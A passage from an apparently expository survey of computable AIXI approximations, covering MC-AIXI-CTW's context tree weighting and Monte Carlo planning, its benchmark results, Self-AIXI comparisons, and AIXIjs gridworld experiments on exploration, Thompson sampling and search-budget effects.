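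Several groups have trained neural networks that could serve as ρ. Suwandi cites work from 2019 and 2024 in which networks trained on many different tasks learned to adapt their predictions to the history with their parameters fixed. Others have proposed that large language models approximate Solomonoff's prior. Suwandi points out that none of this work establishes a value of η for any particular network.

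### MC-AIXI-CTW

An older approach keeps an exact Bayesian mixture but uses a smaller class of environments. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) used this approach to build an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW, which they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI.

The agent writes its history as a string of bits. Each candidate environment is a tree that sorts histories by their most recent bits and keeps a separate estimate for each resulting context. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a context, the estimated probability of a 1 is (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1). After three ones and one zero, this probability is 0.7.

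There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and more than 200 billion that look back at most six. The agent looked back up to 96. Context tree weighting makes this possible because it computes the exact mixture over all the trees with one short calculation per level. At each node, it averages two probabilities for the bits seen there:

P(node) = 1/2 · P(bits, if the tree stops here) + 1/2 · P(left branch) · P(right branch)

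Each further split costs a factor of two, so small trees start with more weight, much as short programs do in the universal prior.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search instead of expectimax. It repeatedly simulates m steps into the future, drawing each percept from the mixture and updating the mixture's weights after each one. At a history the search has already visited, it picks the action with the highest sum of average simulated reward and a bonus for rarely tried actions. Once it leaves the visited part of the tree, it acts at random until step m. Its value estimates converge to the exact m-step expectimax values as the number of simulations grows without limit.

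Some of the theory carries over. If the next percept depends in a fixed way on a fixed number of recent steps, the expected total squared error in any policy's value grows at most logarithmically with the agent's lifetime. The logarithm appears because the agent must estimate a probability for every context. For an exact mixture that contains μ, the total stays finite when the planning horizon is bounded. Veness and colleagues argue that Hutter's self-optimising theorem also applies if the environment is ergodic, but they concede that their argument isn't completely rigorous because the theorem assumes a countable class.

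They tested the agent on nine tasks. In the tiger task, it faces two doors, one hiding a tiger (reward −100) and the other gold (+10). It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent starts seated, can hear the tiger only while seated and must stand up before opening a door.

On eight of the tasks, Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. The agents first learned while taking many random actions, then acted for 5,000 steps without exploring. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both algorithms in every available comparison, and it came close to the optimum with the resources listed in the table. The last two columns compare tree search with a simpler planner that optimizes only the first action and averages over random continuations.

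| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Reward per step, tree search | Reward per step, simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
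| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5 million | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Tree search made a large difference only in the extended tiger task, where listening is useful only if the agent later stands up and opens the right door, which seldom happens in random continuations. Veness and colleagues conclude that in the other tasks, an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

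The comparison also shows that asymptotic optimality does not imply fast learning. Active-LZ learned much more slowly than U-Tree, even though Active-LZ has been proven asymptotically optimal for environments with a fixed memory length and U-Tree has no such guarantee.

The ninth task was a version of the video game Pacman in which the agent sees only nearby walls and the food and ghosts in its line of sight. The game has about 10⁶⁰ hidden states. Over 250,000 steps, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. More experience and more simulations each raised its score.

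These experiments don't test how AIXI explores. The agent planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, which is often too short to show that exploring will increase its reward, so Veness and colleagues forced it to take random actions. In the extended tiger task, about 60% of its actions were still random at step 50,000. The good results support the predictor and the search, but the experiments couldn't show the good-enough effect, which makes AIXI stop exploring, because the random actions kept the agent exploring.

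The model class is also much narrower than AIXI's. Veness and colleagues expect the agent to do poorly in environments that no tree of limited depth predicts well, and they consider it unrealistic to think the agent could handle real images or sound.

### Learned actions inside the search

Catt and colleagues compared an approximation of Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own later actions, with an approximation of AIXI. Both used context tree weighting for prediction and Monte Carlo tree search to estimate values. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

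The convergence theorem for Self-AIXI doesn't predict this advantage. Exact AIXI has the highest possible value in the mixture, so exact Self-AIXI can at best match it. The advantage must come from the approximation, most likely because a short search wastes fewer simulations when the agent's next actions are predicted well.

An earlier experiment by Veness and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced the random continuations in their search with a learned prediction of the agent's own choices. This significantly improved performance in the cheese maze with the same number of simulations, and results were similar on the other tasks they tried.

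### Gridworld comparisons in AIXIjs

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents software that runs several universal agents in a web browser. The main test is a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and −10 for bumping into a wall. One tile, the dispenser, looks like any other but gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 on each step the agent spends there. Most comparisons average 50 runs of 200 steps, with 600 simulations per action and a search depth of six.

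Aslanides used two kinds of model. In the first, the agent knows everything except which tile has the dispenser. In the second, it is uncertain about each tile separately, including where the walls are and how many dispensers exist.

Three of the agents ignore reward and only explore. One maximises information gain, as BayesExp does when it explores. The other two look for percepts to which the mixture assigns low probability, but score them differently. The table shows the share of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

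| Agent | Unknown dispenser position only | Uncertain about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77% ± 21 | 99% ± 1 |
| Improbable percepts, bounded score | 66% ± 27 | 87% ± 8 |
| Improbable percepts, logarithmic score | 66% ± 30 | 73% ± 10 |

The result agrees with the theory of exploration. A dispenser that gives reward at random never becomes predictable, so the two agents that seek improbable percepts stay there once they find it. When Aslanides put a source of random percepts next to the starting point, both stopped exploring almost immediately, while the information seeker carried on. However, the weak result for the logarithmic score may be due to the search, which has to scale values to a known range, because this score has no upper limit.

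Thompson sampling did much worse than Bayes-optimal planning. None of its 50 runs found the dispenser before step 50. Each time it draws a candidate position, it goes to that tile and waits for the rest of its planning horizon, although four steps there without reward are enough to rule the tile out with more than 99% confidence. This fits the earlier examples in which Thompson sampling initially collects far less reward than a Bayes-optimal agent.

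Part of the gap came from the search. If the sampled dispenser is more than six steps away, the search can't reach it and the agent does nothing useful. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter's *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) repeated the comparison with a search depth of ten and 100 milliseconds of computing time per action for each agent. Thompson sampling came closer to the Bayesian agent's performance, because it plans in one environment at a time and can run more simulations in the same time.

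In the 2016 gridworld tests, the two agents that seek improbable percepts earned more reward than the Bayesian agent that was trying to maximise it. They had an incidental advantage, because the maze's only source of noise was also its only source of reward. Aslanides still found the result puzzling, repeated it with 2,000 simulations per action for the Bayesian agent, and left open whether the code had a bug. The optimality theorem doesn't rule the result out, because it concerns the average over all dispenser positions and these runs used one fixed maze. The shallow search may also have contributed, and more simulations at the same depth wouldn't have fixed that.

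The other puzzle is that the two reports contradict each other. In 2016, Aslanides found that the Bayesian agent earned considerably less when it was uncertain about every tile, and attributed this to its having more to learn. In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues found that the agent earned significantly more under the same uncertainty, and attributed this to its having more to learn, which kept it exploring. Both explanations are plausible, so the experiments don't settle which kind of model is better.

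### When the search budget decides the result

Aslanides measured the effect of the search using an agent that already knew its environment, so any shortfall had to come from planning or from chance in the rewards. With very few simulations, the agent never reached the dispenser, even though it knew where it was. It needed about 400 simulations per action to do reasonably well, and approached the optimum with more.

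A second test used a chain of states in which the agent can take a reward of 4 now or wait six steps for 1,000. The outcome depended on the constant that sets the search's bonus for rarely tried actions. At 0.01, the agent took the small rewards. From 0.05 to 0.5, it reliably waited for the large one. At 1 and above, it found the large reward only some of the time.

Search depth is the more serious limit for questions about AIXI. With γ = 0.99, six steps cover only 6% of the discount weight, so an agent with this search is far more short-sighted than its discount implies. If it fails to explore, the cause may be the prior, as in Orseau's theorem, or the benefit of exploring may lie beyond step six.

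Aslanides and colleagues found that the Bayesian agent did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one 75% of the time. An exact planner should do at least as well with the reliable dispenser, which gives more reward and can be identified immediately. They attribute the result to the search, because the agent quickly rules out the tiles it has visited and few of the remaining candidates are within the six steps it looks ahead.

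### What a finite run can show about a limit

A theorem about limits does not constrain behaviour over any finite number of steps, so no simulation can refute it. But a short run can still show what happens in the limit if the agent's beliefs stop changing during the run.

Aslanides tested a dogmatic prior in AIXIjs by giving the agent a strong but not certain belief that the tiles next to its starting corner were traps with a penalty of 5 per step for ever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was 1 per step. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the entire run and never received a positive reward. Waiting gives the agent no information about the neighbouring tiles, so its beliefs and best action are the same at step 200 as at step 1. An exact planner would therefore stay there for ever, as the theory predicts. An approximate planner might eventually leave by mistake,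 because a search based on random samples sometimes picks the wrong action.

Rounding can also free an agent that would stay stuck if the arithmetic were exact. Another agent in AIXIjs works through its hypotheses in a fixed order, acting on each one until the evidence rules it out. Its first hypothesis puts the dispenser in the starting corner. Each step there without a reward multiplies the probability of that hypothesis by about 0.25 but never makes it zero, so the agent would wait in the corner for ever. Aslanides notes that on a real computer the probability would eventually become too small to store, and the program would round it to zero. In standard double-precision arithmetic, this would happen after roughly 540 steps, and the agent would then move on.

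Suwandi proposes tests that avoid such ambiguities by using finitely many environments, a fixed number of steps and rational probabilities. A program can then calculate the optimal values and the coverage of every branch exactly, so researchers could tell how much of an agent's loss comes from its predictor and how much from its search. Each test would cover only its own finite class of environments.
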